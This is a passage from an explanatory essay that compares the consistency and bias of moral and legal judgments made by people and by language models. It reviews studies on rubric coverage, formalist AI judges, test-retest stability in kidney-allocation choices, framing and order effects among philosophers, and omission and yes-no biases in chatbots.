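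The benchmark's biggest gap is the lack of a clear human score. To check the rubrics, six experts wrote analyses of 30 dilemmas at three levels of quality, and five others wrote good analyses that argued for the opposite action. The two sets of good analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could be chance, which suggests that the rubrics don't favour one verdict. It is unclear how these scores compare with the models' scores, because the paper's formula runs from −1 to 1 while its text describes a scale from 0 to 100. If 0.53 is on the formula's scale, it corresponds to about 77 out of 100, slightly above what strong models earn for their final answers. If it means 53 out of 100, the experts did much worse than those models. In either case, the experts' analyses were only about 500 words long, while the models had no length limit.

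### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar think *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. (Seth Lazar also worked on the more sceptical study by Kilov and colleagues.) Zhu and Lazar argue that a good answer to a dilemma selects and organises points, so it leaves out much of what its author knows. The philosophers who wrote the rubrics were instead listing what an answer might be expected to cover. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and used GPT-oss-120b to check how much of the philosophers' rubric appeared in the model's for 100 dilemmas.

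The table ranks the models by that share, adjusted for the importance of each criterion. The last column gives each model's score for its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas. The "8B" in the small models' names means eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leading models are far larger.

| Model | Share of the philosophers' rubric captured | Score for an ordinary answer |
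|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent, and Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know nearly all the considerations that experts do. They take the small models' results as further support, because even a weak model had the relevant moral knowledge.

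The small models' results may also point to a weakness in the test. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. A test that puts a model small enough to run on a laptop level with one of the strongest models of its time probably can't tell good moral judges from poor ones. One reason may be that the test doesn't penalize a model for listing too much. Points such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" and "weighs honesty against kindness" fit almost any dilemma, so a long list of them will match much of what a philosopher wrote. Comparing each philosopher's rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma would help check this. If the wrong rubric captured 60 per cent, for instance, 86 per cent would be much less impressive.

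Zhu and Lazar also counted the criteria that only one side had mentioned. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, 5,748 criteria appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in a philosopher's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They had chosen these dilemmas to favour the philosophers, so the ratio might be higher elsewhere. But many of the models' extra criteria are about how to write a good analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The categories closest to the kidney case are consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations that come with a role. In these categories the numbers are nearly equal, with 1,448 criteria found only in the models' rubrics and 1,330 found only in the philosophers'. Deception and dignity came up much more often in the models' rubrics, and people's careers and reputations came up more often in the philosophers'.

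The paper's most optimistic result comes from rewriting the rubrics. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this instruction, for instance by requiring a "suitable and humane" response where the underlying point was simpler. They replaced these with more general versions and rescored the models' old answers. The average score over 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

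Making a criterion more general nearly always makes it easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise somewhat. Some of the stricter wording was surely flawed, since a criterion that combines two requirements will fail an answer that meets only the more important one. But when a philosopher asks for an honest explanation of a particular harm, that may be a reasonable demand for the precision that separates a good analysis from a vague one. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the easier rubrics are little help in judging which of them reasons better.

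Two of the models being scored also did much of the work of sorting and rewriting the criteria. GPT-5.4 helped decide which criteria were unique to one side, identified overly specific criteria, and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This doesn't seem to have produced crude favouritism, since GPT-5.4 gained slightly more than average from the rewriting and Gemini slightly less. But the two models may have similar standards for what makes a criterion reasonable, which would benefit answers from similar models. Philosophers could test this by rewriting a sample of the criteria without seeing the models' versions.

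There is good evidence that current models can list most of what a philosopher would list, given a clearly written dilemma. This doesn't contradict the results of Kilov and colleagues, whose models struggled when nobody had tidied the case first. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent rubrics and still fail on such messy cases. They also concede that their method can't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. For patients A and B, we would know that the model lists both the waiting and the extra years of life, but not whether it weighs them well.

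### Judges who depart from the law

Judges have to reach a verdict, not just list considerations, and researchers can check that verdict against the law. This standard doesn't come from the public's ratings or a philosopher's list, although a legally correct verdict may still be unjust.

The first of these experiments didn't involve AI. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether an earlier ruling, or precedent, supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. Each judge saw one of the four combinations. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the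 two defendants. Law professors asked to predict the result had expected the precedent to matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's character.

With about eight judges for each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. But when researchers later gave the same case to 91 students from elite US law schools, the students, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details.

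In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025), of the University of Chicago Law School, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's portrayal did not. They then tried to make it act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), reports that even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call it a "formalist", a judge who applies only the legal rules.

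Their 2026 follow-up used a drier case, taken from an experiment with 61 federal judges in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident, which affected whether damages were capped. The researchers varied where the accident took place, which party seemed more sympathetic, and whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, which determined the legal test. One test was a rule to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while the other was a standard to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which gives the judge more discretion.

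The judges had 50 minutes, and the law influenced them surprisingly little. The published paper finds at best weak evidence that the law mattered at all, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time. However, an earlier version, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2021), reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Klerman and Spamann's own summary, in Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, describes some bias towards the injured party under both tests.

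When Posner and Saran gave this case to models, the two newest, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were the most formalist. They chose the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models departed from the law, as the judges had. Formalism therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of language models, although the 2025 summary, which Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, described GPT-4o's behaviour as deeply embedded in its architecture.

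### Better judgment or missing discretion?

The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a Washington Post comment that the first result shows either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran say the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have never settled.

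People who favour strict judges usually point out that the law should treat similar cases alike, and that citizens need to know in advance what it requires. On this view, a judge who upholds one conviction and overturns another because the second defendant seems nicer has clearly made a mistake. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) summarises the barrister Zoe McCallum's argument for preferring a robot judge, which is that an AI knows the law thoroughly, doesn't let the time of day affect its decisions, and is less biased than people.

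The opposing argument is that nobody can write rules that give the right result in every case. A rule against vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance if a judge applied it literally. Judges therefore need discretion to depart from a strict reading when following it would be unjust or absurd. Posner and Saran lean this way. They argue that experienced judges are generally better at the job than law students, so if AI decides cases as students do, it probably lacks something that experience teaches. In a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran say in their summary that strict AI could be useful where emotion might cloud a judge's mind, but they doubt there are many such cases.

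The comparison with students suggests, but does not show, that experience makes people better at deciding when to depart from precedent. Someone can be better at a job overall and still be worse at one part of it. Experienced drivers, for example, are safer than learners but less likely to check their mirrors. We would need evidence that the departures from precedent led to better decisions, and neither experiment provides any.

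The details of the war crimes case make the discretion argument harder to accept. Judges are supposed to use discretion to respond to something that matters, and a defendant's appealing character has little to do with whether a court applied the law correctly. If the judges thought it did matter, they could have said so in their reasons, but they didn't. Posner would reply that written opinions follow a convention. He says that judges justify their decisions in formal legal terms whatever moved them, and that AI learns from this "official story" rather than from how judges really decide. This may explain why the judges didn't mention the defendant's character, but it doesn't show that they had a good unstated reason for their decision.

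Downes offers another defence of human judges, which is that they can sense many differences between cases that they couldn't name or explain, and that AI is too simple to do the same. People often do notice things before they can put them into words, but an observer can't tell an unspoken sense of justice from an unspoken prejudice. Spamann and Klöhn did identify what had swayed the judges they studied, and it was how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

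The car accident gives the discretion argument more support. Wanting injured people to receive full compensation is a recognisable moral view, and many of the judges seem to have acted on it. Where the legal test was a standard, they may also have been using freedom that the standard gave them, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, in which case some of their departures weren't errors. However, some of the judges appear to have been confused. Those who should have applied the "most significant relationship" standard tended to decide by the older rule about where the accident happened, and Posner says that some made factual or legal mistakes. Federal judges usually have clerks to research technical questions like this one, but here they worked alone and had less than an hour. GPT-5's perfect record shows that it avoids such mistakes, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do if the correct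 legal answer were cruel.

An experiment could separate wisdom from bias by varying the kind of sympathetic fact in a case. Some versions would include a fact that plausibly should count, such as evidence that the defendant had acted under threat, and others one that shouldn't, such as a pleasant manner in court. A judge with good discretion would respond to the threat and ignore the manner. A strict formalist would ignore both unless the law mentioned them, and a biased judge would respond to both. The existing experiments tested only facts that their designers considered legally irrelevant, so judges and models that ignored those facts always counted as following the law.

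### Cases the law doesn't settle

Many disputes never reach a court because the law is clear, and those that do often involve a gap in it. Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three kinds of gap in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). A case may be new in a way the law didn't anticipate, the legal standard may be too imprecise to determine whether the facts meet it, or the judge may have to weigh values that have no common measure. In all three, they argue, judges must rely on human values that are contested and keep changing, so judging can't be reduced to computation.

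The argument is persuasive about rules written in advance, which can't cover a case that nobody foresaw. But a language model doesn't work through a list of rules, and it will produce a verdict and reasons for a new case as readily as for an old one. We need experiments to find out whether those verdicts are any good. The two experiments with judges don't settle this, because in both the researchers treated one answer as legally correct.

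A few studies have begun to look at vaguer questions, such as what a "reasonable person" would have done, which courts often ask. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes how Duke University researchers compared chatbots with people on such questions. The chatbots came close in some areas but showed worrying trends. The comparison tests whether chatbots share ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable, which is close to the legal standard.

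Several years before ChatGPT, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a different test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that if an AI can write arguments that persuade as well as a good lawyer's, the same technology could produce judges that we should accept as no less reliable than human ones. Posner agrees that AI already writes polished opinions that are hard to distinguish from those of human judges, but he objects that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision. That is a serious problem for Volokh's test, but it applies to people as well. Readers of the opinions in the war crimes experiment would not have known that the defendant's character had made any difference.

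When the law leaves a choice of values open, it may also matter which model gives the answer. Lawyers have long argued about whether a contract is a promise to be kept or an option to perform or pay damages. In *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, argues that this debate has moved to AI and that choosing a language model is now an act of legal judgment. GPT-5 seems to follow the law strictly in the car accident case, but strictness gives no guidance where the law permits either course. A model that advises a client on whether to break a contract has to lean towards one view of contracts or the other.

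## Do people or models give steadier answers to the same moral question?

Posner and Saran needed a correct answer to find out whether GPT-5 decided the car accident case correctly, but researchers can test whether a judge is steady without one. They present the same case again later and count how often the verdict changes. This measure, called test-retest stability, can reveal mistakes but not a constant bias.

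### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life gained, dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session and took part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers reshuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features each time, so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

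For each repeated case $S$, they calculated person $i$'s stability as

$$RS(S;i)=\frac{\text{times } i \text{ gave their more frequent answer to } S}{\text{times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were steadiest when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and less steady when the features were evenly split. These figures come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Less patient participants would probably have changed their answers more.

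*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier, smaller studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The second analysed answers from 52 people. They gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time in easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time in three contested cases. Only five people never changed an answer to any repeated case. The first study, with 19 people and simpler descriptions of the patients, found somewhat steadier answers. Such changes don't seem to be limited to decisions about kidneys, since the paper cites earlier work in which 8 to 20 per cent of people changed sides on whether to sacrifice some lives to save others.

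They also compared each person's judgments between sessions across all 60 possible pairs of patients. They fitted a statistical model to the person's choices in one session and used it to predict that person's choice for every pair. In the second study, predictions from two sessions by the same person agreed 80 per cent of the time on average, while predictions for two different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. People probably agree with themselves more than this seven-point gap suggests, because the comparison between people used models fitted to all their sessions, while the comparison within a person used less accurate models fitted to one session each. Even an artificial judge who followed a fixed rule reached only 89 per cent by the single-session method.

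### Noise and second thoughts

A person who is tired or distracted may switch to the other patient without having thought of anything new, and that change is noise. But someone who favoured the younger patient may also reconsider and decide that six years of waiting should count for more. The stability score counts both kinds of change the same way. Suppose one person sees a case six times and answers A, A, A, B, B, B, while another answers A, B, A, B, A, B. Both score 50 per cent, the lowest possible score, but the first may have changed their mind once for a good reason, while the second seems to be answering at random.

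Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the changes. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one contested case. Changes were more common when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick either without being inconsistent, though the choice still matters to the patients.

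Keswani and colleagues found that the further apart two sessions were, the less the models fitted to them agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Pure noise should be no worse after a week than after a day, so some people's priorities were probably shifting. Many participants also relied on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them or just become tired of reading about eight features. The researchers say they can't tell which from the choices alone.

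Some people revise their moral views when they have to explain them. In a small study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney decisions, and four of them changed their opinions during the conversation.

In a repetition test, a language model starts each conversation from the same parameters with no memory of the last one, so if the text is identical, a different verdict comes from the random choice of tokens. A simple count of changed verdicts therefore penalises people for learning between sessions, which the models in these tests could not do.

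### Models on repeated and rewritten cases

The most detailed study of models, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe an everyday conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each judged every post three times. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

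Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three versions made surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, one to the first person without the forum's slang and one to the third person about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a claim that the narrator's friends agreed with them. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all 100 kept the central conflict.

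A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict on the original post. The last two columns of the table come from a smaller test on 100 unaltered posts. For that test, the researchers either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate block of text that developers use to direct a model.

| Model | Posts without three identical verdicts | Surface edits | New viewpoint | Persuasive cues | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
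|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The viewpoint result is striking because who is to blame shouldn't depend on whether the story says "I" or "the main person". Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed most often, and those that blamed only the other party changed least. But when the researchers changed the viewpoint, they also replaced the forum's answer labels, such as "Not the Asshole", with labels about who was "at fault". That changes the question slightly, since a person can be at fault for forgetting a birthday without being an asshole. Some of the 24.3 per cent may therefore reflect a sensible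 response to a different question, and only a version that kept the original labels could show how much.

The persuasive cues had smaller and sometimes surprising effects. The strongest was a remark that other people thought the narrator was wrong, which raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. When narrators insisted that they did nothing wrong, the share blaming only the narrator rose by 1.9 points. In one post, a man knew that caffeine made his girlfriend anxious and had questioned her choice to drink tea. Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him after he added, "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

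It is hard to say which of these changes were mistakes, because a narrator's admission of having reacted this way before gives the judge some evidence, but a confident tone gives very little. The cues also flipped verdicts only about three percentage points more often than the surface edits did, so on average they had little more effect than an irrelevant sentence.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider how the question is asked to be the largest source of instability. In a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts from different structured ways of asking agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. (The appendix's model-by-model figures imply about 73 per cent.) However, they balanced this sample so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts are the steadiest. The sample therefore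 had a larger share of fragile cases, so its rates look worse beside the 7.5 and 24.3 per cent from the full collection.

The models' verdicts changed 55 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them only the post, with no instructions or answer labels, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 per cent, and about a fifth of replies offered advice without judging anyone. Some of the changes are probably misclassifications, because another model sorted these free-form replies into the five verdicts and matched human labellers only about half the time.

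Letting models reason at length before answering barely made their verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured formats in 69 per cent of cases with extended reasoning and 68 per cent without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for V3.

### Putting the figures on one scale

Models look slightly steadier than people, at 4 to 13 per cent against 6 to 20 per cent, but the two ranges measure different things. The range for people is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one. The range for models is the share of cases in which a model's three verdicts were not all the same. When those verdicts split two to one, only one of the three departs from the model's usual answer.

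DeepSeek V3 failed to give three identical verdicts in 13.4 of every 100 cases. In nearly all of those, one verdict differed from the other two, so about 13.4 of every 300 verdicts were out of line, or 4.5 per cent. Three-way splits would count for more, but they were rare. The same conversion gives 3.3 per cent for Qwen, 2.1 for Claude and 1.3 for GPT-4.1. On the measure used for humans, the models therefore look much steadier than people.

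This comparison still isn't fair, because the studies used different cases. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer less than 1 per cent of the time in easy cases and about 13 per cent of the time in contested ones. In a test with nine easy cases for every contested one, the average would be about 2 per cent, which is within the models' range. The mix of easy and contested cases could account for the whole difference.

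Measured inconsistency also depends on the number of repetitions. Someone who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer, on average, 25 per cent of the time over three trials, 34 per cent over six and 38 per cent over ten. The models had three trials, while the people in the larger kidney study had at least six. The people also answered days apart and saw a reshuffled layout each time, whereas the models got the same text.

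The models also had more possible answers, with five verdicts where people chose between two patients. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 19 configurations of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models about kidney cases ten times each, using scales of five or seven points. Depending on the question, the median share of answers that matched a model's most frequent one was 63 to 84 per cent. That is no higher than the human figures, but on these scales a move from "probably yes" to "definitely yes" counts as a change, which it wouldn't in a choice between two patients.

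The same confusion of units affects one of the conclusions of van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They regard the 7.5 per cent of flips after surface edits as mostly noise, because it falls within the models' 4 to 13 per cent of self-disagreement. Suppose that in some case a model gives its less likely verdict with probability $p$, and only two verdicts are in play. The chance that three runs won't all match is $3p(1-p)$. The chance that a fourth run will differ from the majority of those three is

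$$p(1-p)\,[1+4p(1-p)]$$

If an edit makes no difference, the expected flip rate is always between one third and two thirds of the self-disagreement rate. An average self-disagreement of 8.3 per cent should therefore produce flips in only about 3 to 6 per cent of cases. For GPT-4.1 the expected range is 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, but the actual figure was 7.3. Surface edits seem to have changed some verdicts, though not always wrongly, since one edit removed the narrator's height and weight from a dispute about body image.

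### Why a repeatable model can still be fragile

How consistently a model answers the same question depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how often it picks a less probable token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token and will nearly always repeat its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a model's verdicts more consistent without making them better, and so can training for consistency.

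A model with low randomness puts nearly all the probability on one verdict for a given prompt, but it may favour a different verdict if the wording changes. A model might blame the narrator 99 per cent of the time under one wording and 2 per cent under another, and it would look extremely steady to anyone who tested only one of them. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models when a prompt was repeated, but it changed the most verdicts when the instructions moved. Repeating a prompt can still help identify unstable cases, because cases where a model's verdict varied on repetition were also more likely to flip after a rewrite, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

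Kidney cases show the same pattern. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two patients in 14 cases, repeating each case 60 times at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.3 70B departed from its usual choice in only 0.24 per cent of its answers. But when the researchers described patient B before patient A, its usual choice changed in two of the 14 cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's changed in five and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. All the changes were in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

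*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) found that a model's answers to differently framed versions of a scenario under one ethical theory contradicted each other in up to 78 per cent of comparisons. This figure is much more alarming, but it deserves less weight because the study tested three small models (Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B) on a few scenarios. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions.

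Moral judgments can also be too steady, staying the same when the question's meaning has changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test in which researchers changed the meaning of a moral scenario by changing a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same. A test that rewarded only unchanged verdicts would have scored the models above the people.

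### The experiment that is missing

A fair comparison would give people and models the same cases, answer options and number of repetitions. Both would see exact repeats, reshuffled layouts and rewritten versions. Some rewrites would keep the meaning and others would change it, so that scoring could give credit for changing a verdict when the facts change. The cases would range from easy to contested, with separate results for each level. People who changed their answer would explain why, which would help separate reconsideration from random variation.

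No published study seems to have compared how steadily people and models answer the same moral questions. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) shows that such a comparison is feasible. It tested people and four models (ChatGLM3-6B, a DeepSeek model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B) with repeated and reworded personality questionnaires, and the people were steadier in both tests. That result may not hold for moral questions, because people know a lot about their own personalities but may be much less sure which of two strangers should get a kidney.

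Dickerson and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison on moral questions, since they took their cases from studies with human participants, including the one by Boerstler and colleagues. On the 14 simple choices, models departed from their usual answer between 0.24 and 6.19 per cent of the time, while 17.31 per cent of human answers went against the majority. But the human figure mostly measures disagreement between people, so a group in which nobody ever changed their mind could produce it.

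Their position test allows a rough comparison with the people who saw reshuffled patients. If a model always chooses one patient in the first layout and the other in the second, half its answers differ from whichever choice is counted as usual. Reversals in 0 to 36 per cent of cases therefore mean departures in about 0 to 18 per cent of answers, with a median of 7 per cent across the nine models. The human range was 6 to 20 per cent, but people mostly faced harder cases, since nine of the 14 cases given to the models varied only one feature. So models repeat themselves more reliably than people when the text is identical, but much of that advantage may disappear when the layout changes. The newest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026.

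## Whose moral judgments are more biased?

If changing the order in which two patients are described changes a judge's verdict, the change might go in either direction. If the judge favors the patient described first more often than it should, it has a bias, meaning a systematic lean caused by something that should not matter.

Deciding which features should not matter is itself a moral judgment, and it is easier for some features than for others. Hardly anyone thinks the order in which patients are described should decide who gets a kidney. Age is harder, because many countries forbid age discrimination but a younger patient will usually get more years from the organ.

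### Philosophers and the order of the questions

If training in ethics protected people against such biases, professional philosophers should be less prone to them than other academics. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested this twice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented philosophers and two comparison groups with familiar moral cases in different orders. Some cases contrasted harming someone by acting with harming them by failing to act. Others involved questions of moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills somebody is more to blame than one who gets home safely. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of the comparison groups.

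*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* repeated the test in 2015 with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was flipping a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it hits one person. The other was either pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor.

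The order of the cases alone moved the average rating of flipping the switch from slightly good (3.2) when it came first to slightly bad (4.2) when it came second. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between pushing and switching. The share who rated the two the same was 24 per cent when switching came first and 45 per cent when it came second. Philosophers were not detectably less affected than the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share rose from 26 to 56 per cent, though so few specialists took part that their larger shift may be due to chance.

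These shifts are hard to defend as learning. Somebody who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that flipping the switch also kills a person. But 77 per cent of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem, on which the boxcar cases are based, so they had little to learn from seeing the other version. The order of the cases affected them just as much.

The study also tested a framing effect, which is a change of verdict caused by the wording rather than the facts. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read instead that 600 people would die under Program A, which describes the same outcome. (Others read a version about a nuclear meltdown, and the results combine the two.)

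| Share choosing the gamble | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

The philosophers' slightly larger difference could be due to chance, but the study was big enough to show that they weren't much less susceptible. Thinking longer didn't help either. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took nearly twice as long as the rest, but the effects were about the same size.

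Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss a possible excuse for the framing effect, which is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". It would then make sense to gamble only under the second wording. However, each participant then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, and these second choices were closer to an even split. If people were simply reading the numbers as minimums, the wording should have had the same effect both times.

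Expertise can still reduce some biases. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* found that gruesome descriptions of an injury influenced judges' and attorneys' decisions less than other people's. Lawyers may get more practice at ignoring gruesome details than philosophers get at ignoring the order of two thought experiments. But the judges in the war crimes experiment seem to have been influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was.

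### Models that prefer to leave things alone

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between people and models. It reports four studies, three with human participants. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 responded to the same dilemmas, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to help a patient die, following a moral rule conflicted with doing the most good. The other nine, such as whether a household should save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

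On the 13 moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than the people and usually recommended doing nothing. On the other nine questions, the models were more altruistic overall. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. On these figures, the models' whole lead in altruism comes from questions where helping required no change.

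The second study, with 474 new participants, found the omission bias again and a second bias, a tendency to answer "no". A third, with 491 people, found both biases in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. A dilemma like one in 404 Media's article shows how to tell the two biases apart. You have an important call, and your roommate needs help with a serious problem.

| Situation | Question | What "no" means |
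|---|---|---|
| You are already on the call | Do you leave to help? | Stay on the call |
| You are already on the call | Do you stay on instead of helping? | Leave and help |
| You are already helping | Do you leave to join the call? | Keep helping |
| You are already helping | Do you keep helping instead of joining? | Leave and join the call |

A judge with an omission bias recommends helping more often when you are already with your roommate than when you are on the call. A judge with a bias towards "no" tends to give that answer in every row, so reversing the question reverses its advice. In the Reddit dilemmas, reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model.

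But wording also sways people. Changing "saved" to "die" shifted philosophers' answers by 47 points, more than reversing the question shifted any of these models' answers. The two experiments tested different biases in different kinds of people, so neither supports a general claim that wording sways models more than people. Cheung and colleagues show only that these four models had a larger omission bias than the public and a yes-no bias that the public barely had.

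In their fourth study, they looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one that its developer had trained further as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. This is good evidence that chatbot training introduced these biases in Llama, but the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

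Maier told Dolan that the human ratings behind chatbot training are not enough to detect such biases. A rater normally sees the reply to only one version of a question. "No, I wouldn't leave the call" may be sensible advice, but the rater can't tell from it that the model would also have said no if asked about staying. The blind comparisons with Appiah had the same limitation, so a model could have received excellent ratings despite a large yes-no bias.

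### Why a model says "no"

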